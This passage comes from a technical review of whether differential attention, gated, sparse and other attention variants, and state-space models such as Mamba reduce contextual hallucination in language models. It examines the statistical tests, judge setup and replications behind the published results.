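Here b counts the documents on which only the ordinary model passed, and c counts those on which only the differential model passed. On XSum, c has to be 9 more than b. If b is 5 and c is 14, z is 2.1 and the gap passes the threshold. If b is 20 and c is 29, z is only 1.3 and the gap does not pass. The published totals fit both cases, so only the verdicts on individual documents could show whether the gap passes.

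Neither test accounts for differences between training runs. Two models with the same architecture and data will still differ because they start from different random weights. The experiment has only one model of each kind, so it can't separate this variation from the effect of the architecture. If the pass rates of repeated runs had a standard deviation of 4 points, including that variation would lower z in the pooled comparison from 3.8 to about 1.7. The true standard deviation could be much smaller, but nobody has measured it for this test.

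### What the judge measured

The published description doesn't make clear whether GPT-4o had the source documents when it judged the responses. It mentions only a reference answer for each response. The appendices don't include the judge's instructions, and Microsoft's public code folder, *Diff-Transformer*, has no evaluation scripts. The experiment follows the protocol of Chuang and colleagues, so the judge may have had the documents as well.

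If GPT-4o saw only the references, the XSum scores are especially doubtful. The references are sentences written by BBC journalists, and they often include background missing from the article, so GPT-4o could pass a summary that guessed the background and fail a faithful one that left it out. Such mistakes don't easily explain the gap between the two models, though, because they would shrink it if GPT-4o made them equally often for both.

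*Differential Transformer* justifies using GPT-4o by citing two studies that found good agreement with human annotators. In one, Chuang and colleagues checked 70 summaries from a chat model, but not question answering or the less orderly output of a base model.

Base models are hard to test this way because they may continue past the answer and, for example, invent another question. The ordinary model failed more than half the time on every dataset, and the differential model did so on four of the six. Some of these failures may have little to do with reading the document. The published description leaves out how the researchers prompted the models and where they cut off the responses.

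The differential model could also have passed more often because its responses were shorter. On the three summarization datasets combined, the pass rate was 39% for the ordinary model and 52% for the differential model. If every claim had the same independent chance of being supported, making 29% fewer claims would be enough to produce this difference. *Differential Transformer* doesn't give response lengths for this test, but in a separate maths test, after further training, the differential model's reasoning was 11% shorter than the ordinary model's (6,144 tokens against 6,913).

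The question-answering items have another problem. They come from LongBench, a collection of tasks whose inputs often exceed 4,096 tokens. The researchers ran the hallucination test on the original 4,096-token models, not the versions they had extended to 64,000 tokens, and they don't explain how they handled longer inputs. If they cut them short, some answers were missing from the text, and the test partly measured what the models did without the evidence. Otherwise, it partly measured how well each model coped with lengths it had never seen in training.

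The researchers also adopted Chuang and colleagues' narrower definition of hallucination, which covers only cases where the context holds the correct facts, so the experiment can't show whether differential attention helps when a passage contradicts what the model learned in training. The experiment also counts answers from memory as correct if they are right. The questions in HotpotQA and 2WikiMQA are about subjects on Wikipedia, so a model that had learned more in training could pass more often without using the passage any better.

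### A better language model overall

The differential model may well have learned more than the ordinary one. *Differential Transformer* compares how fast each architecture's loss falls with training, and estimates that a 3-billion-parameter differential model trained on 160 billion tokens is as good as an ordinary one trained on 251 billion, which means it needs 64% as much training text. It also estimates that a differential model needs about 60% as many parameters. One with 6.8 billion matches an ordinary model with 11 billion, and one with 7.8 billion matches an ordinary model with 13.1 billion.

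The estimate for training text is more useful than the one for model size, because every model in the size comparison trained on only about 10 billion tokens, less than one token per parameter for the largest. Models in practical use train on far more text, and the advantage may be different for them. The 3-billion-parameter models in the training-text comparison trained on up to 360 billion tokens.

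So the hallucination test compared an ordinary model with one that performed as if it had been trained on over 50% more text. Better models tend to be more faithful regardless of their attention mechanism. In Pham and colleagues' tests, for example, larger models made fewer unfaithful reasoning steps. Some of the 10.8-point gap could therefore come from the Differential Transformer being a better model overall.

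A fairer test of the explanation would compare the two models at equal loss. The researchers measured both models' loss every 40 billion tokens, so they may already have what this test requires. If the 64% ratio holds, the differential model trained on about 230 billion tokens should have the same loss as the ordinary one trained on 360 billion. If the differential model still hallucinated less, better prediction in general would not be enough to explain the result.

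Matching on loss would remove some of the benefit under test if differential attention lowers the loss partly by helping the model use the context. A developer with a fixed amount of training text also wants the more faithful model and may not care why it is more faithful. For that developer, the existing comparison is the right kind, rather than one matched on loss, though differential attention also made training slower.

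On seven standard benchmarks in the paper, the differential model's average was only 0.8 points higher than the ordinary model's without examples in the prompt (56.2% against 55.4%) and 1.6 points higher with five examples. Its advantage on hallucination was much larger, at 10.8 points, which suggests a more specific improvement than better general quality. But the standard benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice, and scores on different kinds of test don't rise at the same rate, so the gaps are hard to compare.

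The maths results support the view that the differential model is better in general. The researchers trained the long-context versions of both models on another 20 billion tokens of synthetic maths, and the differential model then scored 11.3 points higher on average across eight tests. Many of these tests consist of short word problems with little irrelevant text to ignore, so attention noise should matter much less than it does for hallucination, yet the gap is as large. In the conference slides for *Differential Transformer*, the researchers interpret the maths gains as a sign that reasoning depends on using context well. That is possible, but the gains could also arise because the differential model is easier to train.

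*Differential Transformer* says the improvement "possibly stems from" better focus on essential information. It supports this with an earlier finding that misallocated attention is a main reason for contextual hallucination, but that finding comes from a study of multimodal models, which read images as well as text.

### Retrieval and attention

The strongest evidence for the designers' explanation comes from a retrieval test. The designers hid sentences in a text, each giving a "magic number" for a different city, and asked the model for the numbers of one or two cities. The table shows the accuracy that *Differential Transformer* reports for texts of 4,000 tokens.

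| Sentences hidden | Cities asked about | Ordinary | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 85% | 92% |
| 4 | 2 | 62% | 84% |
| 6 | 2 | 55% | 85% |

The two models do equally well when no similar sentences surround the target, and the gap between them widens as similar sentences are added, which is the pattern noise cancellation predicts. Each figure averages five positions with 50 samples each, so the 30-point gap is far too large to be sampling error. Confusing the target with a similar sentence also resembles a real error in document question answering, where a model finds the right kind of fact but attaches it to the wrong thing.

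The researchers ran a harder version with eight hidden sentences and one question, using the models they had extended to 64,000 tokens. They also measured how much attention each model gave to the answer in a retrieval task. The next table shows both sets of results, with accuracy at the full 64,000 tokens.

| Position of the answer | Attention on it, ordinary | Attention on it, differential | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, differential |
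|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.03 | 0.27 | 4% | 60% |
| A quarter in | 0.03 | 0.30 | 12% | 88% |
| Middle | 0.03 | 0.31 | 70% | 92% |
| Three quarters in | 0.07 | 0.32 | 72% | 90% |
| End | 0.09 | 0.40 | 100% | 100% |

The differential model put four to ten times as much attention on the answer as the ordinary model did, and it was usually more accurate. But the accuracy figures are erratic. When the answer was at the start of a 32,000-token text, the ordinary model was right 88% of the time and the differential model 44%. The ordinary model's average accuracy across all answer positions was 50% at 40,000 tokens but 78% at 56,000.

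Attention share is also a poor guide to accuracy within the ordinary model. The model gave the answer 0.03 of its attention at each of the first three positions, yet its accuracy there ranged from 4% to 70%. When the answer was at the end, the model was right every time, at every length, although it gave the answer only 0.09 of its attention. The comparison is rough because the paper doesn't give the text length for the attention figures, which may come from shorter texts. Still, an ordinary transformer can evidently retrieve a fact perfectly with most of its attention elsewhere.

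The paper doesn't fully account for the differential model's attention either. When the answer was in the middle of the context, 0.31 of the attention went to the answer and 0.02 to irrelevant text. The remaining two-thirds went elsewhere, perhaps to the question or the first token.

The researchers measured attention while the models retrieved magic numbers. In the summarization and question-answering tests, they measured hallucination but not attention. To connect the two, they would have to show that the responses that improved were those where the standard Transformer had attended to the wrong text. Without that evidence, the retrieval results make it plausible that better attention reduces errors caused by similar distractors, such as mixing up two passages in HotpotQA. They are less relevant to invented details in a summary of a single news story, which may contain no competing fact.

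### Independent retraining

Three other groups have trained a differential transformer and an ordinary one on the same data. The largest comparison is in Meta's *Multi-Token Attention* (Golovneva, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used the differential transformer as a baseline for its own attention mechanism. The team trained models of 880 million parameters on 105 billion tokens, then trained them further on longer texts. Kong and colleagues used models of 400 million parameters, and *Differential Backpack Language Models* (Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues, 2026) used models of 70 million.

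| Retraining | Measure | Ordinary | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golovneva and colleagues | perplexity (lower is better) | 11.25 | 11.14 |
| Golovneva and colleagues, after longer texts | perplexity | 11.02 | 10.89 |
| Kong and colleagues | average on 11 tests (higher is better) | 42.4% | 42.9% |
| Skianis and colleagues | perplexity | 21.09 | 21.00 |

*Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss. The differential model had slightly lower perplexity each time. Golovneva and colleagues' first pair of figures, which averages two training runs of each model, amounts to a difference in loss of about 0.01, compared with 0.025 for the original 1.4-billion-parameter models. The model sizes and training data differ, so this doesn't contradict the original result, but the general advantage may be smaller than "65% of the training tokens" suggests. Researchers who use a design as a baseline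 also have less reason than its inventors to tune it well.

Golovneva and colleagues found that the differential model averaged 43.9% on nine standard benchmarks and the ordinary one 43.7%, a smaller gap than the variation they report between runs. Unlike in the original tests, the differential model still beat the ordinary one without per-head normalization (11.19 against 11.25, where lower is better).

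Skianis and colleagues treat their result as a tie, which seems right, since they trained each model once and the gap is tiny. They were mainly interested in Backpack models, which predict the next word from a weighted sum of fixed vectors for word senses. Replacing the ordinary weights in that sum with differential ones lowered perplexity from 24.60 to 23.52. When they also put differential attention in the underlying transformer, perplexity rose to 24.78. Like Ye and colleagues, they point out that an ordinary transformer can also subtract, but they conclude that it therefore gains little from negative attention weights. Results from a 70-million-parameter model are weak evidence about larger ones, but their argument bears on whether the general advantage will hold up.

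The retrieval advantage has held up much better. In Golovneva and colleagues' test with six sentences hidden in 4,000 tokens, after the extra training on longer texts, the differential model was right 60.0% of the time and the ordinary one 31.9%. Before that training, the gap was 11 points in 2,000 tokens. Both tests used 500 samples per setting, and the researchers shuffled the hidden sentences so that a model couldn't do well by favouring the first or last.

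Their results also help with the loss-matching problem. One version of their own mechanism, which lets neighbouring attention weights influence one another, had almost the same perplexity as the differential model (10.92 against 10.89) but found the right sentence 79.0% of the time. Models with nearly equal loss can therefore differ greatly in retrieval, depending on how their attention works. General quality is thus unlikely to explain the differential model's lead, but no comparable evidence exists for hallucination.

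None of the three groups repeated the hallucination test, and no one else appears to have done so. The closest test they ran is BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about supplied passages. The differential model scored 3.4 points higher than the ordinary one in Golovneva and colleagues' tests and 6.5 points lower in Kong and colleagues'. In the original pair of models, it scored 2.8 points lower without examples in the prompt and 1.9 points higher with five. Most of these scores are about what a model would get by always answering yes, so they are very weak evidence of how well the models read the passages.

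There is also no result for a fully differential model after instruction tuning. Kong and colleagues tested DEX, their add-on for existing models, in instruction-tuned versions of Llama-8B, but their six tests covered general knowledge, science questions, instruction following, maths, code and exam questions, not faithfulness to a document. This matters because instruction tuning, which roughly halved the rate at which GPT-3 made things up, can change faithfulness more than differential attention did in the original experiment. One base model's advantage over another could shrink or disappear once both have learned to stick to the text.

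## Gated, sparse and other modified forms of attention

Differential attention is one of many changes to softmax attention. Others add gates or extra terms, average or mix the scores, or limit which tokens a head can attend to. Before large language models became common, several groups tried such changes in summarization and dialogue and checked whether outputs were faithful to the source. Researchers have mostly tested the current designs for other things.

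### Early attempts in summarization and dialogue

In *Focus Attention*, Aralikatte, Narayan and colleagues (2021) made two summarizers favour words related to the source. When the model attends to a source token, their mechanism raises the scores of similar words in the vocabulary. On one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, the share that a trained classifier judged faithful rose from 21.5% to 22.7% for one summarizer and from 27.0% to 27.3% for the other, PEGASUS. None of the faithfulness gains for PEGASUS was statistically significant. The mechanism keeps the ordinary attention formula, so it is closer to decoding methods that boost words from the source than to differential attention.

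In *A Controllable Model of Grounded Response Generation*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2020) restricted attention in a dialogue model that read a conversation and several sentences from a web page. Tokens in one of those sentences could not attend to tokens in another. Human judges compared the model's replies with those of the same model using ordinary attention. They found the restricted model's reply more consistent with the web page in 28.1% of pairs and the ordinary model's in 27.6%, and called the rest ties.

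In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) used sparse attention so that a model could read seven retrieved passages before writing a long answer. The system led a public leaderboard, but replacing the passages with random ones hardly changed its answers. The answers' overlap with reference answers fell only from 24.4 to 24.2, and human judges had no clear preference. At least 81% of the validation questions were paraphrases of training questions, so the model often didn't need the passages. Sparse attention didn't make the model use its sources, but it didn't cause the problem either, since systems with ordinary attention had it too.

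The best early result came from a model that could process longer documents. In *Efficient Attentions for Long Document Summarization*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2021) had each head attend to source tokens only at fixed intervals, with different starting points so that the heads together covered the whole document. This saved enough memory for the model to process over 10,000 words of a government report, compared with at most 5,000 before. Human judges found fewer unfaithful errors in the summaries, most likely because of the extra text. When all models processed the same 1,024 tokens, the new attention scored lower than full attention on overlap with reference summaries of government reports (48.5 against 50.1) and about the same on medical papers.

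### A gate on each head's output

Alibaba's Qwen team adds a gate after the head has combined the values. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, write it as

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

The gated output is Y ⊙ σ(XW), where Y is the head's output, X is the current token's vector and W is a learned matrix. The sigmoid σ turns each entry of XW into a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. If a head's output is (0.15, 0.83) and its gate is (0.1, 0.9), the result is about (0.02, 0.75). The gate can suppress one kind of information, but it acts after the averaging, so it can't separate a relevant token's contribution from an irrelevant one's.

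The gate lets a head contribute almost nothing when no token is relevant, as in version 2 of differential attention, so the head relies less on an attention sink. In the Qwen team's tests, the gate cut the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%.

The team trained models with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active for each token, on 400 billion tokens. The gate lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76, a drop in loss of about 0.045. Giving the ordinary model 50% more query heads, which adds as many parameters as the gate, lowered perplexity only to 5.95. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate lowered perplexity much less, from 6.18 to 6.13.

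Some of the benefit may have little to do with where the model attends. Normalizing each head's output, without a gate, lowered the larger model's perplexity to 5.85. This reduced the loss by 0.03, slightly more than differential attention did in its designers' tests with 1.4 billion parameters. The designers found that normalization made almost no difference to an ordinary transformer, so its effect seems to depend on the model. Anyone testing a new attention mechanism that includes normalization should also add it to the baseline.

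Qiu and colleagues also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter models on texts of 32,000 tokens and ran RULER, a set of long-context tests that includes finding hidden facts. At 32,000 tokens, the ordinary model scored 79.5 and the gated one 79.8. Moving nearly half of the attention off the first token made almost no difference at lengths the model had trained on, which suggests that attention on an irrelevant token is often harmless. The gate did help when the team extended both models to 128,000 tokens without further training. The ordinary model then scored 31.7 and the gated one 58.8.

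### A learned sink term in the softmax

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models give each head a learned number b, which adds a term to the denominator of the softmax:

weight on token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(sₖ))

Here sⱼ is the score of token j, and the sum covers all visible tokens. The extra term takes a share of the weight but has no value vector, so that share adds nothing to the output.

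Suppose b is 2, so exp(b) is 7.39. If a head attends to four tokens and every score is 0, the weights add up to 4/11.39, or 35%, instead of 100%. In the earlier example with "opened 1909", where one token matched well, the exponentials summed to 65.71, so the weights would add up to 90%. The weight on "1909" would fall from 83% to 75%.

The sink term shrinks all the attention weights by the same factor, so "1909" still has 83% of the weight that remains. The term therefore works like a simple gate. It can stop a head from passing on noise when no token is relevant, but it doesn't help the head favour a relevant token over the others.

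OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in 2025 without a matched version that uses the ordinary softmax. Vectara's leaderboards include the model's hallucination rates, but these can't isolate the effect of its sink term without that comparison.

### Averaging several sets of scores

Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025), in *Integral Transformer*, treat noise as random fluctuation in the scores, which averaging should reduce. Each head computes S sets of queries and keys and averages their scores before the softmax:

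softmax((1/S) Σ QₛKₛᵀ/√d)V

They argue that differential attention removes too much attention, because attention to special tokens such as the start-of-text marker helps a model work. In their small differential model, 41% of heads on average gave that marker a negative weight.

The averaging mostly rescales the attention scores. To keep the model the same size, the method divides each head's width among the S sets, so a head 96 entries wide with eight sets has eight queries of 12 entries each. Adding the eight dot products gives the same number as one dot product between vectors of 96 entries, but the sum is divided by 8 × √12, or 27.7, instead of √96, or 9.8. Unless the position encoding treats the eight parts differently, the new head is an ordinary head with its scores divided by about 2.8. An ordinary head could learn the same weights, so any gain probably comes from easier training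 and not from cancelling noise.

Kobyzev and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens and compared their average scores on eight general benchmarks. The ordinary model scored 47.2%. A model with differential attention in the upper half of its layers scored 47.6%, and one with averaging in those layers scored 48.9%.

They also ran LongBench, which includes four of the six datasets that "Differential Transformer" used to test for hallucination. The scores below measure overlap with a reference answer or summary.

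| Dataset | Ordinary | Differential | Integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper | 9.2 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| HotpotQA | 5.9 | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| 2WikiMQA | 14.3 | 13.0 | 11.7 |
| MultiNews | 7.0 | 6.3 | 8.2 |

The differential model did slightly worse than the ordinary one on all four, whereas in the original hallucination test it did better on all of them. This isn't a failed replication, since overlap with a reference is a poor measure of faithfulness and all the scores are very low, partly because the researchers extended the models to four times the text length they had trained on. Still, the advantage evidently doesn't appear in every setting. Over all sixteen LongBench datasets, the differential model beat the ordinary one on five, and the Integral model beat the ordinary one on twelve.

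### Mixing neighbouring scores and heads

An ordinary score compares one query with one key. This makes it hard to find a sentence that mentions two things, such as "Forth" and "opened", in a text about many bridges. One head can find every "Forth" and another every "opened", but neither can pick out the place where the two occur together. Multi-Token Attention, by Golovneva and colleagues, adds up the scores of nearby pairs:

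score(i, j) = Σ θ(a, b) × q(i−a)·k(j−b)/√d

The sum covers six query positions and eleven key positions, and θ holds learned coefficients. Suppose "Forth" and "opened" each score 3 where they match, and both coefficients are 1. A sentence with both words gets 6 and a sentence with only one gets 3, so the softmax gives the first about 20 times as much weight. Without the mixing, the two would have equal weight.

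After the softmax, the design also combines the weights of two heads, A₁ and A₂:

new A₁ = w₁₁A₁ + w₁₂A₂

If the learned number w₁₂ is negative, the model subtracts one head from another, much as in differential attention. The trained models often learned to do this although nothing required it, which is modest evidence that subtraction is useful.

In an artificial task, a model had to find the one block of letters that contained two given letters. The ordinary transformer's error rate averaged 52% over three runs but varied greatly between them, while the new design's was 0.1%. The gains were smaller in the language models that the team trained, where perplexity fell from 11.25 to 11.09 and the average score on nine benchmarks rose from 43.7% to 44.4%. The design does not yet work with the fast software that most models use to compute attention.

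Retrieval improved much more. In the test with six hidden sentences, the full new design found the right one 67.0% of the time, about twice as often as the ordinary model. The version without per-head normalization did better, at 79.0%, although its perplexity was slightly worse (10.92 against 10.85). Normalization therefore improved text prediction slightly but made retrieval worse. If prediction and retrieval can move in opposite directions, neither can safely replace a direct test of faithfulness.

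### Attending only to selected tokens

Sparse attention saves computation by letting each query see only a selected set of tokens. The weight on a selected token j is

exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ)

where the sum covers only the selected tokens. Every other token gets zero.

This could reduce attention noise. In the earlier example, adding a thousand irrelevant tokens cut the weight on "1909" from 83% to 5%. Keeping only the 64 best matches would raise it to 43%. But if the selection misses "1909", its weight is zero, however well it would have matched.

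DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from 2025, uses a small trained scoring network to select at most 2,048 earlier tokens for each query to attend to. DeepSeek made it by training an existing model of 671 billion parameters on nearly a trillion more tokens, and reported benchmark scores close to those of the earlier version. The benchmarks covered areas such as knowledge, maths and coding, but not faithfulness to a document. An earlier DeepSeek design, Native Sparse Attention, combines sparse attention with gates, and Qiu and colleagues point out that its published results don't separate the effects of the two.

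*Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) combines token selection with an output gate and reports that reading a 128,000-token input costs about an eleventh as much. Several of its figures for a model with only the gate, including the share of attention on the first token (4.8%), are identical to the Qwen team's, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

### Whether selection drops the decisive passage

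Ren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity in Long-Context Foundation Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, tested whether the choice of tokens can change an answer. They imposed sparse attention, which selected text in blocks, on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models looked up values in long lists or judged scientific claims. For each item, the researchers forced the selection to include either the block with the right evidence or one with wrong evidence, and measured

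margin = log p(wrong answer) − log p(right answer)

The wrong evidence significantly raised the margin in 13 of 16 combinations of model, task and degree of sparsity. The largest average increase was 2.08, which multiplies the odds of the wrong answer against the right one by eight. The smallest significant increase was 0.02, which hardly matters. Mistral-7B's margin on scientific claims did not change significantly.

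So a bad selection can cause an error, but this experiment forced the selection and doesn't show how often a model selects badly on its own. In a second experiment, the researchers put three short cards in the prompt: one with the right answer, one with a wrong answer and one with only filler. The models' own selection kept both answer cards far more often than the filler. This eases the worry that selection will drop the relevant passage, but it favoured the wrong answer about as much as the right one.

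Ren and colleagues then compared the influence of the misleading card under sparse and full attention. For Qwen3-8B on the lookup task, sparse attention reduced that influence by 0.31 at the mildest setting and increased it by 0.93 at the most aggressive. For Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the influence at both settings. Three tests that pooled the results showed no overall effect. They note that such opposite effects can cancel out in an average score, so DeepSeek's model could get different questions wrong even though its benchmark results are similar.

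All four models were trained with full attention. DeepSeek trained its model with token selection in place, so the model could adapt to it, and these results may overstate the risk for such designs. The risk also depends on the task, because summarizing a long report requires passages from throughout it, whereas answering a question about one clause requires only a few tokens. A fair test would give the same documents to a sparse model and an otherwise identical full-attention model, vary the position of the decisive passage, and check whether the sparse model's selection omitted that passage each time it gave an unsupported answer.

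### What the designers measured

| Design and model | Training tokens | General result, baseline → new design | Retrieval, baseline → new design | Faithfulness to a supplied text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output gate, 15 billion parameters | 400 billion | perplexity 6.03 → 5.76 | not reported | not measured |
| Output gate, 1.7 billion | 3.5 trillion | perplexity 6.18 → 6.13 | RULER at 32,000 tokens: 79.5 → 79.8 | not measured |
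| Sink term, gpt-oss-120b | not disclosed | no matched baseline | no matched baseline | Vectara's leaderboards only |
| Integral Transformer, 1.2 billion | 128 billion | eight benchmarks: 47.2% → 48.9% | LongBench: mixed | only overlap with references |
| Multi-Token Attention, 880 million | 105 billion | perplexity 11.25 → 11.09 | six hidden sentences: 31.9% → 67.0% | not measured |
| Selected tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | nearly 1 trillion on top of an existing model | benchmarks about equal | not compared here | not measured |

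Several of these designs have made language models slightly better, and one has made retrieval much better. But no one appears to have run FACTS Grounding, RAGTruth's tasks or FaithEval on a matched pair of models with and without one of the designs, so we don't know whether any of them reduces contextual hallucination.

### Why better retrieval may not reduce hallucination

Magic-number tests only require a model to find a stated fact and copy it. A summary contains many claims in new words, and any of them can be unsupported by the source even if the model found the right sentence.

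Aralikatte and colleagues give an example of a PEGASUS summary of an article about Australia expelling an Israeli diplomat over forged Australian passports linked to the killing of a Hamas operative in Dubai. The summary correctly mentioned the diplomat, the fake passports and the killing, but wrongly added that the passports were used 436 kilometres from Canberra. It would still have passed a test that checked only which country's passports were involved.

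PEGASUS wrote that summary when the researchers had it pick words partly at random. On an automatic measure of whether the article implied the summary, the model scored 43.6 when it searched for the most probable wording and 22.7 when it picked at random from the likelier words. This faithfulness score fell by almost half with no change to the model's attention mechanism or weights.

*Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) draws a similar distinction between translation and summarization. Translation models that hallucinate tend to ignore the source almost entirely, while summarizers often attend to the right source tokens but then infer more than the evidence allows. Better retrieval should help more with errors that come from ignoring the source.

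In *ReDeEP*, the model was already attending most to the right section in 77.5% of its hallucinations. If that held for other models, an architecture that always found the right section but changed nothing else could prevent at most roughly 22.5% of hallucinations. The preventable share should be higher in tasks with many similar passages.

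## Models that replace some or all attention

Gated attention and most sparse designs keep a separate key and value for every earlier token, so a head can in principle attend to any part of the earlier text. State-space models instead merge each token, in order, into a running state of fixed size, so producing the next token takes the same amount of computation however long the document is. However, a model may lose a detail before it reaches a question that depends on it.

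### A state of fixed size

In its simplest form, a state-space layer updates its state h with each new input x and computes its output y from the result:

hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ

yₜ = Chₜ

A sets how much of the old state survives, B sets what the new token adds, and C sets what the layer reads out. Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0, A is 0.5 and B is 1. The inputs 8, 2 and 4 take the state to 8, 6 and 7. The inputs 4, 4 and 4 take it to 4, 6 and 7. Both sequences end in the same state, so the model cannot distinguish between them afterwards.

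States in real models are far larger. Mamba, a state-space design from 2023, also lets B and C depend on the current token, so a model can learn to store a date and mostly skip filler. But if the question comes after the document, the model has to select what to store before it processes the question.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove a limit on copying that holds for every model with a fixed-size state. A state of m bits has 2ᵐ possible values, and each value leads to one output. If the model has to repeat a random string of L letters from an alphabet of D, then

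share of strings copied correctly ≤ 2ᵐ / Dᴸ

A model with a 100-bit state can hold any string of 21 letters from a 26-letter alphabet. It can copy at most 9% of 22-letter strings and almost no 25-letter strings.

This limit rarely matters at ordinary lengths. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and ordinary prose takes less room than random tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a state-space model will misread a two-page contract. Whether it does depends on how well the model has been trained to use its state.

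They also prove that a transformer with only two layers can copy much longer strings. The transformer finds where the last few tokens occurred earlier and outputs the token that came next. This method fails if the same run of tokens occurs twice, and it needs more memory as the text gets longer.

### Copying and recall in practice

When Jelassi and colleagues trained small models to copy strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. They then compared pretrained Pythia transformers with pretrained Mamba models, both trained on the Pile, a public text collection. Each model read a list of names and phone numbers and had to give one person's number. When the list had 70 or more entries, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, even though Mamba models generally predict text slightly better than Pythia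 models of the same size.

The gap was smaller on a more natural task, answering questions about a paragraph. The two models with 2.8 billion parameters did about equally well on short paragraphs, but Mamba's score fell faster as the paragraphs got longer. The test had only 50 questions at each length.

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) had already found a similar weakness in an older group of attention-free designs. On tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the text but rarely in training, such as a surname after a first name, a small Hyena model had a perplexity of 5.00, compared with 2.16 for a transformer. On all other tokens, Hyena was slightly better (12.28 against 12.45). The recalled tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average perplexity gap between the attention-free designs and transformers. Hyena mixes tokens with fixed weights, whereas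 Mamba adjusts to each token, so these figures don't directly apply to Mamba.

*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) tested whether scale solves the problem. It compared transformers and state-space models with about 8 billion parameters, trained on the same text. After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, the transformer looked up phone numbers almost perfectly in lists of up to 4,096 tokens, the length of the longest texts in its training. The state-space models, Mamba and its successor Mamba-2, began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens.

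More training nearly closed the gap between Mamba-2 and the transformer on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but Mamba-2 still had trouble with the phone book task. On MMLU, it trailed by 17 points after training on 1.1 trillion tokens and by 1.4 points after 3.5 trillion.

The wrong numbers usually shared several digits with the right one, a pattern Waleffe and colleagues call "fuzzy memory". Someone relying on a document could easily miss such an error, because a phone number or contract sum with one wrong digit looks as plausible as the correct one.

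Mamba was more accurate when the person was named before the list, but its accuracy still fell well before 4,096 tokens. In a simpler lookup task, small models that Jelassi and colleagues trained from scratch no longer had a disadvantage when the search key came first. Putting the question before the document may help a state-space model because it can then discard most of the text.

### Five matched pairs and a planted falsehood

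Phone-book tests measure whether a model can find a fact it did not see in training. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) tested what happens when the text contradicts something the model learned in training. The study used five pairs of Pythia and Mamba models, from about 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The models in each pair had the same training text and tokenizer and were roughly the same size.

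The test covers 111 facts: 56 capitals, 16 currencies, 15 authors, 12 chemical symbols, 9 painters and 3 facts about planets. Each model first answered without any text. It then read texts of 9 or 31 lines in which a false version of the fact, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", appeared first, in the middle or last among unrelated true statements. That makes six texts per fact, or 666 in all. Two more texts per fact had the true version in the middle. The prompt included an instruction to use only the text, and the question began "According to the text".

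The table shows how many of the 666 false statements each model repeated, and how Mamba's rate changed with length.

| Pythia / Mamba parameters | Pythia repeated | Mamba repeated | Mamba, 9 lines | Mamba, 31 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 / 130 million | 312 | 271 | 44.4% | 36.9% |
| 410 / 370 million | 646 | 427 | 77.5% | 50.8% |
| 1 billion / 790 million | 653 | 542 | 91.9% | 70.9% |
| 1.4 billion each | 648 | 186 | 26.4% | 29.4% |
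| 2.8 billion each | 650 | 566 | 93.7% | 76.3% |

The smallest models often couldn't read the planted line, so Sadi and colleagues don't interpret that pair. In every larger pair, Pythia repeated the falsehood more often than Mamba. In the largest pair, Pythia alone repeated 90 statements and Mamba alone repeated 6, a difference far too large to be chance. Four transformers from other families repeated at least 98.8% of the falsehoods in the longer texts.

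Sadi and colleagues tested two other possible explanations for Mamba's resistance to the planted line. Mamba might have been unable to process the line, so they checked whether models could use true statements in a text to correct answers they had got wrong without one. Mamba might also have got more of the facts right without a text, so they repeated the comparison using only facts that both models got right. All the figures below, except those in the first column, are for 31-line texts.

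| Pair | Facts known without a text, Pythia / Mamba (of 111) | Unknown facts read correctly, Pythia | Unknown facts read correctly, Mamba | Falsehoods repeated on facts both knew, Pythia / Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 / 370 million | 41 / 54 | 68 of 70 | 43 of 57 | 80 / 28 of 87 |
| 1 billion / 790 million | 27 / 97 | 83 of 84 | 14 of 14 | 73 / 40 of 78 |
| 1.4 billion each | 83 / 105 | 28 of 28 | 4 of 6 | 235 / 63 of 243 |
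| 2.8 billion each | 95 / 103 | 16 of 16 | 7 of 8 | 264 / 210 of 279 |

The control for prior knowledge is convincing, since the gap remains in every pair. The reading control is weaker, partly because Mamba read only 43 of 57 facts correctly in the first row, which suggests that poor reading explains part of that pair's gap. In the largest pair, the control uses only eight facts, and a score of seven out of eight is compatible with a true reading rate anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%. The best evidence comes from the model with 790 million parameters, which correctly read all 14 facts it did not already know but repeated only 71% of the falsehoods in texts of the same length.

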